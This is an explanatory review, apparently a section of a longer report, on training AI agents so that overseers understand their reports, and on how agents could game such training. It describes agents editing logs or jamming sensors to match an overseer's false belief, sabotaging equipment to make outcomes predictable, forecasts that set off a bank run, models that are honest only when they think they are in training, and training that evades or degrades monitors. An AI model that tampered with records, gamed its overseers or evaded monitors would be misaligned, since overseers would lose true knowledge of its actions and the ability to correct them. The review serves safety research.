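In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used prediction of behaviour as a training signal. They trained models to write reasoning that helps a reader predict how the model would answer an altered question. In one version, they added a hint to the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the reader had to predict the model's answer without the hint. The reader can do this only if the reasoning reveals whether the hint changed the answer.

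This raised the share of hint-driven answers that the reader caught from 12% to 87% on a set of questions about logical entailment, with false alarms below 3%. The models still followed hints, and Hase and Potts hadn't asked them to stop. In one example about a spouse's stolen donut, the trained model reasons that the act was wrong and then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". An overseer who reads that learns something true and useful about the model.

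The improvement was much narrower than it first appears. When Hase and Potts used varied questions instead of planted hints, accuracy rose by only about 2 points, even though they had chosen cases where the reader couldn't simply rely on its own answer. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from changes in the models' answers rather than better reasoning. A reader that saw only the answers also improved. Training on hints didn't help with the varied questions, nor did training on varied questions help with hints. Training on hints also barely helped with hints that argued against an answer.

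The training method also mattered. The researchers' preferred method rewrites reasoning that fails the test so that it openly mentions the hint, then trains on the rewritten reasoning. Pure reinforcement learning against the same reader did worse on unfamiliar kinds of hint, scoring 67%, compared with 81% for the preferred method, on a measure that combines catches and false alarms. It also made the reasoning about a third longer. An understanding penalty would normally use reinforcement learning, so the weaker result is more relevant.

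Only this read-out can be gamed by changing the answers. An agent can make an overseer's predictions come true by becoming more predictable, without explaining anything. That may be welcome if it means acting consistently, but less so if the agent drops an unusual but correct action because the overseer model wouldn't have expected it. At the water plant, an agent trained this way might leave a pump running through a fault because it leaves the pump running on all other nights.

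Whether an explanation improves a reader's predictions can also depend on the reader's ability. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours of language models and found their causes by experiment. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model claimed that a function returned values from 2 to 9, when it returned 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs, which had been called "max" and "min", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. The researchers then trained models to write similar explanations, and tested whether these helped readers predict the effects of edits like the renaming. The explanations helped weak readers and misled strong ones, because they made specific, confident claims that were often false, so a developer who tested them only on a weak overseer model would have concluded that they worked.

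Karvonen and colleagues trained on written explanations, not on the readers' scores, so this isn't a case of a model gaming the test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where explanations helped readers predict related cases for every model evaluated. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. The positive results concern decisions about neat tables of data, such as patients' heart measurements, while Karvonen and colleagues studied strange mistakes in open-ended conversations. Reports on an agent's work are probably closer to the open-ended conversations.

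### Spotting errors

The overseer at the start of this section, who trusted the agent's verdict every night, would do badly at noticing when the agent is wrong. Transfer questions and predictions of behaviour don't fully test this ability. Wen and colleagues measured it directly by counting how often people approved faulty programs, but they used this to check trained models, not as part of the models' reward.

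Training could measure an overseer model's understanding by testing whether it can find a planted error. After the agent writes its report, the training procedure would change one statement, for example turning "the valve is open" into "the valve is closed", and ask the overseer model to find the change. The agent would get more reward when the overseer model succeeds. A report that only states a conclusion would score badly, because nothing else in it would contradict the altered statement. A report that attaches the sensor reading and explains how the schedule depends on it would score well, because the altered statement would conflict with the rest. The designer would also know the correct answer, because the training procedure planted the error.

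An agent could still game this test. If it wrote every important number twice, or ended each line with a word count, an overseer model could find the altered sentence by checking for mismatches, without understanding the report. The planted errors would also have to resemble the agent's real ones. An overseer who can reliably catch a single reversed word may still miss a schedule built on a wrong assumption, because the sentences in the report all agree with each other.

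## Can the agent change what counts as the truth?

An agent can also lower an understanding penalty by changing the fact, or the record of it, to match what the overseer already believes.

At the water plant, the silent agent receives a penalty of 2.30 because the valve is open and the overseer gives a probability of 0.9 to it being closed. If the agent closes the valve, the overseer's belief becomes true and the penalty falls to $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$. If the agent instead changes the valve's log entry to "closed", and the training procedure takes its ground truth from that log, the penalty also falls to 0.11, even though the valve is still open and the overseer is still wrong.

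Suppose that closing the valve or editing the log takes time worth 1 point, as writing the message did, and that the overseer halts the job if they learn that the valve is open. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are as follows.

| What the agent does | Valve | Overseer's belief | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Open | Wrong | 2.30 | 7.70 |
| Reports the open valve | Open | Right | 0.05 | −0.05 |
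| Closes the valve | Closed | Right | 0.11 | 8.89 |
| Edits the log | Open | Wrong | 0.11 | 8.89 |

A larger $\lambda$ hardly helps, because reporting scores higher than editing the log only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 166. If the overseer also reads the edited log and becomes 95% sure that the valve is closed, the two penalties are equal, so no value of $\lambda$ makes reporting score higher.

Closing the valve may be what the overseer would have wanted, or it may flood a pipe that a repair crew is working on. The penalty is the same either way because it has no term for what the overseer wants. An impact measure with a suitable baseline would at least register that the valve had moved, but it might barely register a changed word in a log, which is a very small physical change.

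A designer can partly solve this problem by specifying a time in the question. If the question is whether the valve was open at midnight, nothing the agent does to the valve at one o'clock changes the answer. Specifying the time also keeps honest reports from being penalized. An overseer who hears that the valve is open will probably send someone to close it. If the training procedure reads the overseer's belief at midnight but checks the valve at one, after it has been closed, an overseer who correctly gave 0.95 to "open" incurs a penalty of $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$, which is worse than if the agent had said nothing.

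Dates don't protect the log, though. Keeping a second copy out of the agent's reach would guard against the edit, but if the agent jams the sensor, the false reading goes into both copies. Dates also don't help with questions about the future, such as whether a pump will fail this week.

### Making the future easier to predict

Even a perfectly informed overseer incurs a penalty when the future is uncertain. If an event has probability $q$, the lowest possible expected log-loss is its entropy,

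$$H(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

For the pump with a 70% chance of failing, the expected penalty is 0.61. If the agent could lower that chance to 5% by servicing the pump, the expected penalty would fall to 0.20. But the agent could also break the pump tonight and report that it's broken, which would bring the penalty close to 0. Unless the task reward depends on the pump, the agent scores better by breaking it than by servicing it.

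Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms find this kind of shortcut. In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Learners trained with plain gradient descent, which adjusts the guesses to reduce the current error, did not take the shortcut. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Many of these learners took the shortcut, because the copying favours whatever lowers the error over many steps.

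Reinforcement learning is normally designed to credit actions for later rewards, so an agent trained on an understanding penalty could find such shortcuts without any added mechanism. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner benefited from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in their simulation of a news recommender.

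*SMiRL* (2019) deliberately rewards an agent for predictability. The agent gets more reward in states that resemble those it has already experienced, so in an unstable environment it has to learn to create and maintain a stable situation. The reward depends on the agent's own surprise, but an agent could use the same skills to reduce an overseer's surprise.

### Forecasts that change what happens

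Beliefs also change events because people act on them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studies a forecaster whose forecast influences the outcome. If the forecaster reports a probability $p$, the event happens with probability $f(p)$. The paper treats a report as honest if $f(p) = p$, meaning the forecast is still correct after people have reacted to it.

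In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The formula is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

which has honest answers at 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected log-loss is 0.33 at both 10% and 90%, so the scoring rule is indifferent between a bank that will probably avoid a run and one that probably won't. But neither answer has the lowest loss. Putting other values into the formula shows that the best report is about 97%, which causes a run with a probability of about 94% and has an expected loss of 0.25. The forecaster does best by setting off a bank run and slightly overstating how likely it is.

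A proper scoring rule guarantees that an honest forecast has the best expected score only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when it does, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, under fairly mild conditions on $f$, the function that maps the forecast to the outcome's actual probability. For events with two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But such a rule must penalize errors at some probabilities exponentially more than errors at others, which makes it impractical. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In their simulations, which used simple linear versions of $f$, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

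*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example closer to the case of an overseer choosing between two plans. A forecaster states how likely an outcome is under each plan, and a decision maker then picks one. The forecaster's score is minus the squared error of the forecast for the chosen plan. The true probabilities are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the decision maker picks the 50% plan and the expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster falsely reports 40% for both, the decision maker picks the 25% plan, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.21.

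An agent has more ways to change what counts as the truth than a forecaster, who affects events only through the forecast. The agent at the water plant chooses what the overseer reads and also runs the pumps.

As one remedy, Oesterheld and colleagues discuss holding the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast, so that training rewards a forecast for matching the outcome but not for changing it. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues follow the same principle. Such training can settle on an honest forecast, but which one depends on where training starts, so the bank could still end up at 90%. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes setting forecasters against each other in a zero-sum contest, where a more predictable world would also help a forecaster's rival. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) removes the forecaster's choice among self-consistent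 answers but deliberately leaves the forecast's influence on the outcome, since people consult forecasters to act on their forecasts.

All of this work depends on someone finding out afterwards what really happened, and Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly assume an objective ground truth. That assumption is reasonable for a bank run, which is hard to miss, but less reasonable for a valve that people can observe only through a sensor the agent controls.

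### Two reporters with the same score

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get the truth out of an AI that has information its overseers can't check.

In their thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the AI carries out the plan with the best-looking footage. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. The chosen plan might protect the diamond, or it might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

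The predictor has to account for the fake somewhere in its calculations to predict the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They want to train a reporter, an additional part of the model that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training data would come from simple situations where people can be confident of the answer.

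Two very different reporters would have the same training loss on this data. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into human terms and states what is true. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and states that. In the simple situations the person's conclusion is correct, so the two reporters give the same answers. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, and people can't label those cases correctly. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

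An overseer model is designed to be a human simulator, so the ground truth has to come from something like a direct translator. If it comes from human labels instead, the penalty may just compare people's conclusions with other people's conclusions. Suppose the agent jams the valve sensor so that it reads "closed". The overseer gives 0.95 to "closed", and a labeller who checks the same sensor records "closed" as the truth. The penalty is 0.05, the same as for an honest report.

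Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person, and then labels the footage, knowing what really happened. A reporter that imitates the second person would give wrong answers whenever that person was fooled. But a reporter could imitate someone who checks for every weakness in the camera that a human could think of. It would pass every test the operator could devise and still miss tampering that depends on physics no human understands.

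In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One winning proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world has changed only slightly. Suppose a robber steals the diamond after blocking the camera with a screen that shows the diamond in its place. The robber puts the screen up faster in each of ten attempts, and on the tenth it goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it going up. The direct translator says that the diamond is gone in all ten attempts. The human simulator says so in the first nine but says that the diamond is safe in the tenth, so it is penalised for the abrupt change.

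The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the list but reverses the sentence's meaning. With such a predictor, an honest reporter's answers also jump after tiny changes in the predictor's state, and the human simulator's answers may change more smoothly.

The Center rejects a proposal if anyone can describe a possible case, however unlikely, in which it fails. The counterexample therefore shows that the penalty isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that the penalty would fail on the models developers actually train.

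### Why heavy tampering can look safe

Overseers could also look for evidence of tampering afterward, perhaps by asking a second AI to design an experiment that would expose it, such as taking an X-ray of the vault. But the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that an experiment can itself tamper with the sensors, and so produce alarming readings in a vault where nothing was wrong. Overseers could respond by counting steps. If exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch, a vault is suspicious when a short experiment produces an alarming reading.

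The Center then imagines an AI for which $10N + 100$ steps of tampering take $N$ steps to undo. Tampering from scratch takes at least 100 steps, so the shortest alarming experiment in an untouched vault is also 100 steps long.

| Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| 200 | 10 |
| 600 | 50 |
| 1,100 | 100 |
| 2,100 | 200 |

A check that flags any vault whose shortest alarming experiment takes under 50 steps would catch all tampering shorter than 600 steps and miss the rest. After 1,100 steps of tampering, the vault looks as safe as an untouched one. With still more tampering it can look safer, but only if the earlier tampering also makes fresh tampering harder. If it doesn't, the shortest alarming experiment still takes 100 steps.

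These numbers are invented, and a real system might not behave like this, but thorough tampering could plausibly be harder to expose. If the agent at the water plant edits one line of the valve log, the log won't match the flow meter's readings. If it also edits the flow records and the backups, no conflicting record remains. A penalty for detected tampering would discourage the single edit but not the more thorough tampering. Sensors kept out of training might help, although the Center suggests that a human simulator could learn to predict their readings too.

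The AI itself might also be unable to tell real success from faked readings. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers, which picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

that is, whether $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Primes always pass, and almost all other numbers fail. But a few non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561, which is $3 \times 11 \times 17$. Someone who used only this test to search for a prime with some rare extra property might keep finding Carmichael numbers instead.

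A predictor could be in a similar position if it expected the same reading from a closed valve and a jammed sensor, and there was no efficient way to tell which was responsible. Rewarding honest answers would then achieve nothing, because training couldn't find a reporter able to give them. This is speculative, since better tests for primes exist and the Center had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that nobody knew how to tell apart efficiently. Still, the post gives only about a 20% chance that different mechanisms can always be told apart in a way that would rule out sensor tampering.

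### Perfect answers in a simulated world

In a simulated water plant, the training procedure can read the valve's position from the simulator's memory instead of a log. An agent without access to that memory can't edit the ground truth, although it could still close the valve. Many of the experiments on beliefs depend on knowing the truth with this kind of certainty. For example, Abdulhai and colleagues knew whether the house had a garage because they had written the list of facts themselves.

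Several entries for the Alignment Research Center's prize proposed training in simulation. The Center replied that building a wide range of very realistic simulations is prohibitively difficult, and that a model trained only on unrealistic ones would do worse in the real world than its competitors. If developers also train on real data, a reporter that answers truthfully in simulation may not do so outside it. Developers could use a neural network to generate more realistic worlds, but the facts about those worlds would then be hidden in that network's calculations, which brings back the original problem.

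Outside the simulation, the developer can't look up the valve's true position in memory, so they can no longer calculate the penalty with certainty and have to hope that the agent's habits carry over. A simulator also contains only what its designers put in. It can supply the position of a valve, but not the effect of tonight's schedule on a corroded pipe that the designers didn't know about.

An agent might also behave differently once it leaves the simulation. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report, writes in *returning to arc* (2026) that AI systems are already fully aware that they are being evaluated, and gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Such a model could get a perfect score in every simulation it recognised.

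Researchers can get reliable ground truth from a real language model by planting the information themselves. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Because the researchers chose the secrets, they could check which methods uncovered them. The most effective methods involved writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model finish it. However, a secret that researchers deliberately trained into a model may be easier to extract than something the model picked up while learning to predict the world.

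A developer might try to get the ground truth from the agent's own internal activations. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads information a model won't reveal, but it also reports that training can teach a model to evade the method. An understanding penalty that used such a reading as ground truth could provide that training, since the agent would score better whenever the reading agreed with the overseer's false belief.

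### Where the research stands

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year. By 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the approaches in their report as ones "we are no longer pursuing". In 2025 the Center adopted a narrower goal. Its *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding a neural network's outputs. The Center hopes to predict rare failures by analysing how a network works, without waiting for them to occur.

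The part of the Alignment Research Center's agenda closest to the valve problem is mechanistic anomaly detection, noticing when a result looks good for the wrong reason. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from 2026, describes this work as "mostly on the back burner" and says that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a precise conjecture. It also calls the difference between making the world good and making the user think so "a real technical problem", and says that the Center has recently spent very little time on what an AI should align to.

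Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Handing the problem to AI systems may not be easy either. In a 2026 post on automating alignment research, Anthropic lists eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike problems such as deception, which have public benchmarks.

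One group of entries for the Center's prize proposed training a model on judgements from increasingly careful evaluators, each labelled with the evaluator's quality, and then asking the model for the judgement of an evaluator better than any in the data. The Center objected that the model might behave badly when given a label it had never seen in training.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried something similar with one-digit addition. A language model had to say whether a user's answer was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how easily an imaginary evaluator was swayed. The model was given a label describing how suggestible the evaluator was. When it was given a label it had not seen in training, for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, it accepted 21.6% of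 wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

The model learned to follow the labels in six of the nine training runs but not in the other three, a split that the average obscures. The model had also seen honesty rewarded more than flattery during training, for half the range of evaluators. And Harris and colleagues could measure the improvement only because anyone can check one-digit addition, whereas truthful reporting matters most when no overseer can check the reports.

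## Do overseers kept out of training reveal the gaming?

Held-out overseers, which are people or programs whose judgements never enter the agent's training, reveal some of the gaming. If an agent has learned to write for one overseer model, its reports should score worse with a different overseer, and that drop is a sign of gaming. But if the held-out overseer makes the same mistakes as the training one, the scores won't drop even though the agent is gaming them.

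At the water plant, the training overseer could decode the cryptic status line "DV-3: 1". A held-out overseer that can't decode it remains wrong about the valve, and the penalty of 2.30 reveals the gaming. But if the held-out overseer is another strong language model, it probably decodes the line too. Both penalties are then 0.05, even though the real overseer still doesn't know about the valve.

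Some of the tutoring studies already relied on such checks. Chess players rated StudentSim's tutors, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues left their teaching-quality score out of the reward.

### The error that both overseers share

The earlier example of picking the best of 100 policies shows how much a held-out overseer can reveal. Each policy's score was $M = U + E$, where $U$ is a real overseer's understanding and $E$ is the training overseer's error. Suppose a second, held-out overseer model scores the same policies as $M' = U + E'$. $U$, $E$ and $E'$ each have variance 1, $U$ is independent of both errors, and the errors have correlation $r$.

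For normal variables, the expected value of any $X$ given $M = m$ is $m \, \mathrm{Cov}(X, M)/\mathrm{Var}(M)$. The variance of $M$ is 2. The covariance with $M$ is 1 for $U$ and $r$ for $E'$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{2} \qquad \mathbb{E}[M' \mid M = m] = \frac{m(1 + r)}{2}$$

The best of 100 policies has an expected score of 3.55.

| Correlation of errors, $r$ | Training overseer's reading | Held-out overseer's reading | True understanding |
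|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| 0.9 | 3.55 | 3.37 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

If the two overseers' errors are unrelated, the held-out overseer is right on average. With $r = 0.5$, the training overseer's reading is 1.77 too high, but the held-out overseer's is only 0.89 lower. In general, the gap between the readings is $1 - r$ times the overestimate, so a designer who knew $r$ could divide the gap by $1 - r$ to recover the full overestimate.

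Finding $r$ requires data on real people. Two overseer models may agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and a designer can't tell which from their scores alone. In this example, the two sets of scores have a correlation of $(1 + r)/2$ across all policies, which is 0.5 even when the errors are unrelated.

Asking more overseers doesn't remove the bias either. If nine held-out overseers all have $r = 0.5$ with the training overseer, each has an expected reading of 2.66, and so does their average. Extra overseers only reduce the noise around that figure.

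A more accurate held-out overseer helps. If its errors are half as large as the training overseer's and $r$ is still 0.5, the expected reading falls to 2.22. "Accurate" here means good at predicting what a person would understand, so a model that knows more about water plants may be less accurate.

The correlation also has to cover everything the two measurements share, including things outside the overseer models. If both models answer the same test questions, an agent that prints the answers at the top of its report raises both scores. If the agent edits the valve log and the designer scores both models against that log, both scores will be wrong, however different the models are.

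And $r$ is an average over ordinary policies, so a rare flaw barely affects it. In the earlier example, one policy in 1,000 misled the overseer model badly enough to win. A held-out overseer might share that one flaw and little else. Then $r$ would be low, suggesting that the check works, but the check would still miss the winning policy.

### A simulator checked against people

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest check of this kind. People read a short social-media post and judged whether a person or an AI had written it. A language model gave them hints, such as to look for evenly balanced phrases, but did not give a verdict.

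The researchers collected 21,263 of these judgements from 2,452 volunteers and trained a small network to predict them from the post and the hint. They then trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write hints. Its reward was the logarithm of the network's predicted probability that a reader would judge correctly, with small deductions for length and for straying from the original model. This reward is close to the understanding penalty with log-loss, except that the hint writer has no other task and loses no reward when the reader judges correctly.

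Finally, they gave the hints to new volunteers. They also gave new volunteers hints from three other training methods, and used the same network to predict the results.

| What the hint writer trained on | Network's prediction | People's accuracy | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's predictions of human decisions | 71.2% | 63.7% | 7.5 |
| Predictions of a language model's decisions | 55.1% | 55.1% | 0.0 |
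| Whether the hint writer's own verdict was right | 48.4% | 54.7% | −6.3 |
| People's preferences between hints | 51.4% | 54.3% | −2.9 |

The network overestimated people only on the hints trained against it, and it did so for both human-written and AI-written posts, as one would expect from optimisation. Shu and colleagues instead emphasise that its average error was just 4.5 points, which they take as evidence that it copes with new kinds of hints.

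Training still helped a lot. People were right about half the time both without hints and with hints from the untrained model. Training raised their accuracy by about 12.5 points, compared with the 20 points the network predicted, assuming it would have predicted the starting accuracy correctly. In the constructed example, people got half of the predicted improvement.

The test with people doesn't show whether readers learned to recognise AI writing or just followed the direction of the hint. After training, 81.4% of the hints for AI-written posts pointed towards AI authorship, compared with under 40% for every other method. Readers may have been following a verdict that the hints implied, and the new volunteers would have done so as readily as the old ones.

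### When a second model notices

Developers would often prefer to have another program do the checking, since people are slow and expensive. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what someone would say next in an everyday conversation. Another copy of the same model acted as the judge and compared each predicted reply with what the person had really said. It gave up to 2 points in total for similarity of meaning and completeness of information.

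The score climbed to about 1.4, or about 1.8 when the model could reason before replying, but other measures worsened. The average log-probability that the model gave to people's real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 with reasoning. Two human raters compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the original model's reply 36.5% of the time and never preferred a reply from the judge-trained models, whose replies had become long, repetitive and over-accommodating.

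Gandhi and colleagues report that all these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that they had not used for training because of its cost. This supports the idea of a held-out overseer, although they don't report the size of the drop. The two judges had seemed fairly interchangeable beforehand, because their scores correlated at more than 0.5 on both criteria. That correlation was one reason for training on the cheaper judge.

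*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a more detailed case, in which an agent with 32 billion parameters handled customer-service requests by talking to a simulated customer and updating a database. The agent succeeded if the database ended up in the right state, so no judge's opinion affected the result. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, and in one version its "temperature" was set low to make its replies vary less.

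The agent trained with this predictable customer earned more reward, and sooner, than one trained with a more varied customer. It also kept its score when tested with the customer it had trained on. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The agent trained with the varied customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and eventually scored higher than the first agent. Testing with a held-out simulator therefore revealed a problem that testing with the training simulator could not, but it measured only whether the agent completed the task, not what the customer believed afterwards.

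Held-out simulators can also confirm that an improvement is real. *MIMESIS* (2026) replaced GPT-5.5 with a purpose-built simulator as the user that agents trained with, then tested the agents on nine user models not used in training. The change raised the agents' overall score with all nine. This agreement is weaker evidence if the nine models are similar to one another.

### Models that make the same mistakes

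*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies.

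That seems to conflict with the stronger judge that resisted the dialogue tricks. Both results can be true, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes even if the remaining ones are more typical. In the example with normal errors, a held-out overseer with errors half as large and $r = 0.9$ has an expected reading of 2.57, slightly closer to the truth than the 2.66 expected from an equally weak overseer with $r = 0.5$.

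Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent opinions a panel of models provides. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. However many judges of this kind a developer adds, the panel can't get past $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have managed fewer than one. By the same measure, panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three datasets.

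The nine user models in *MIMESIS* may overlap less than this, since they play customers rather than judges. If they overlap as much, their unanimous verdict counts as only about two independent confirmations.

A held-out overseer can make the same errors as the training overseer even if it is built differently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two judges that return only probabilities over a fixed list of answers. In the cases where one of these judges made its most confident errors on graded scales, three ordinary language models made the same error 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the other judge, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

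Some of those "errors" may come from questionable labels. The first judge made 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, and 62 of them were on items where the raters disagreed. Even so, a designer shouldn't treat a second program's confidence as independent support for the first.

For an understanding penalty, the error that overseers are most likely to share is knowing more than the real overseer. Shu and colleagues prompted a language model to stand in for their volunteers, with the same posts and hints. It judged correctly 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the volunteers. They suspect that the model could already recognise AI-written text without the hints. Hints trained on the model's decisions brought people to an estimated 55.2%, compared with 63.8% for hints trained on human decisions. Two strong language models from rival companies would probably both have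 this advantage over a real overseer, and using either would make the hints look more helpful than they were.

### Evasion and degradation

All of this treats $r$ as fixed, but training can change how a held-out overseer performs. The main evidence comes from a 2026 experiment on detectors of cheating.

The researchers trained one open model with 8 billion parameters on programming problems that it could pass by cheating. Its reward was 1 for passing, minus a penalty based on one detector's suspicion score for its answer. Four of the six detectors were language models that read the answer. These were a weak model and a strong one, each used once with access to the trained model's written reasoning and once without. The other two were probes, simple formulas that score a neural network's internal activations for signs of deception or cheating. The probes used activations from a frozen copy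 of the original model as it read the new answers, so only changes in the text could affect their scores. While the model trained against one detector, the researchers tracked the other five as held-out checks.

They distinguish two ways for a detector to fail. Evasion means that cheating looks less suspicious than before, so a fixed alarm threshold misses more of it. Degradation means that the detector has become worse at telling cheating from honest work. To measure degradation they use

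$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{cheating}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sigma}$$

where the two $\mu$ are the average suspicion scores and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of scores around them. It is closely related to the AUROC, the probability that a random cheating answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. For normal distributions with equal spread, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d'$ of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss.

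An invented detector shows why the difference matters. Its scores have a spread of 10, and it raises an alarm above 45.

| | Average score, honest | Average score, cheating | $d'$ | AUROC | Cheating caught | Honest work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 60 | 3 | 0.98 | 93% | 7% |
| Evasion only | 10 | 40 | 3 | 0.98 | 31% | under 0.1% |
| Degradation only | 50 | 60 | 1 | 0.76 | 93% | 69% |

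Moving the threshold from 45 to 25 completely repairs the evaded detector. No threshold repairs the degraded one.

In the experiment, training against a strong language-model detector seemed to make most of the held-out detectors better at separating cheating from honest work. Training against a probe made all the language-model detectors worse, and training against the weak language models seemed to make the probes worse. Most detectors also got slightly worse when the model trained with no detector, presumably because its answers had changed. The model rarely got past the strong detectors.

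In one run, the model trained against a weak detector that could see its reasoning. A strong detector with the same access was held out of training, and its $d'$ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, lowering its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.81. The strong detector still rated cheating as suspicious as before, but it had started to rate honest answers as suspicious too. By the end of the run, the weak detectors and the probes could not tell cheating from honest answers.

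The researchers trained only one starting model, a few dozen times, on one kind of task. They report wide margins of error for many results and advise against relying on any individual figure. They can't explain why some held-out detectors declined more than the detector used in training. They also couldn't have predicted whether training on language models would harm the probes, or whether training on probes would harm the language models. They advise using a held-out check only when some evidence or theory suggests it will survive the training in question.

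Applying this to measures of belief is an inference, because these detectors score how suspicious an answer looks, not what a reader would come to believe. By analogy, an evaded overseer model would predict good understanding from reports that leave people confused but still rank clearer reports higher, while a degraded one would no longer rank them correctly. To tell these failures apart after training, or to reset the scale, a developer would need new reports from the trained agent and real people's answers about them. A developer who chose a held-out overseer model because it did well on ordinary reports would not have these reports or answers.

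### Sensors that the agent can guess

In those experiments, the trained models had no evident reason to take the held-out checks into account. A more capable agent might do so, and the Alignment Research Center's objection to held-out sensors is based on that possibility.

In the Center's diamond vault, a developer could install extra cameras or microphones and never ask the AI to predict their readings. The person labeling the training examples would see these readings and might notice tampering that the main camera missed.

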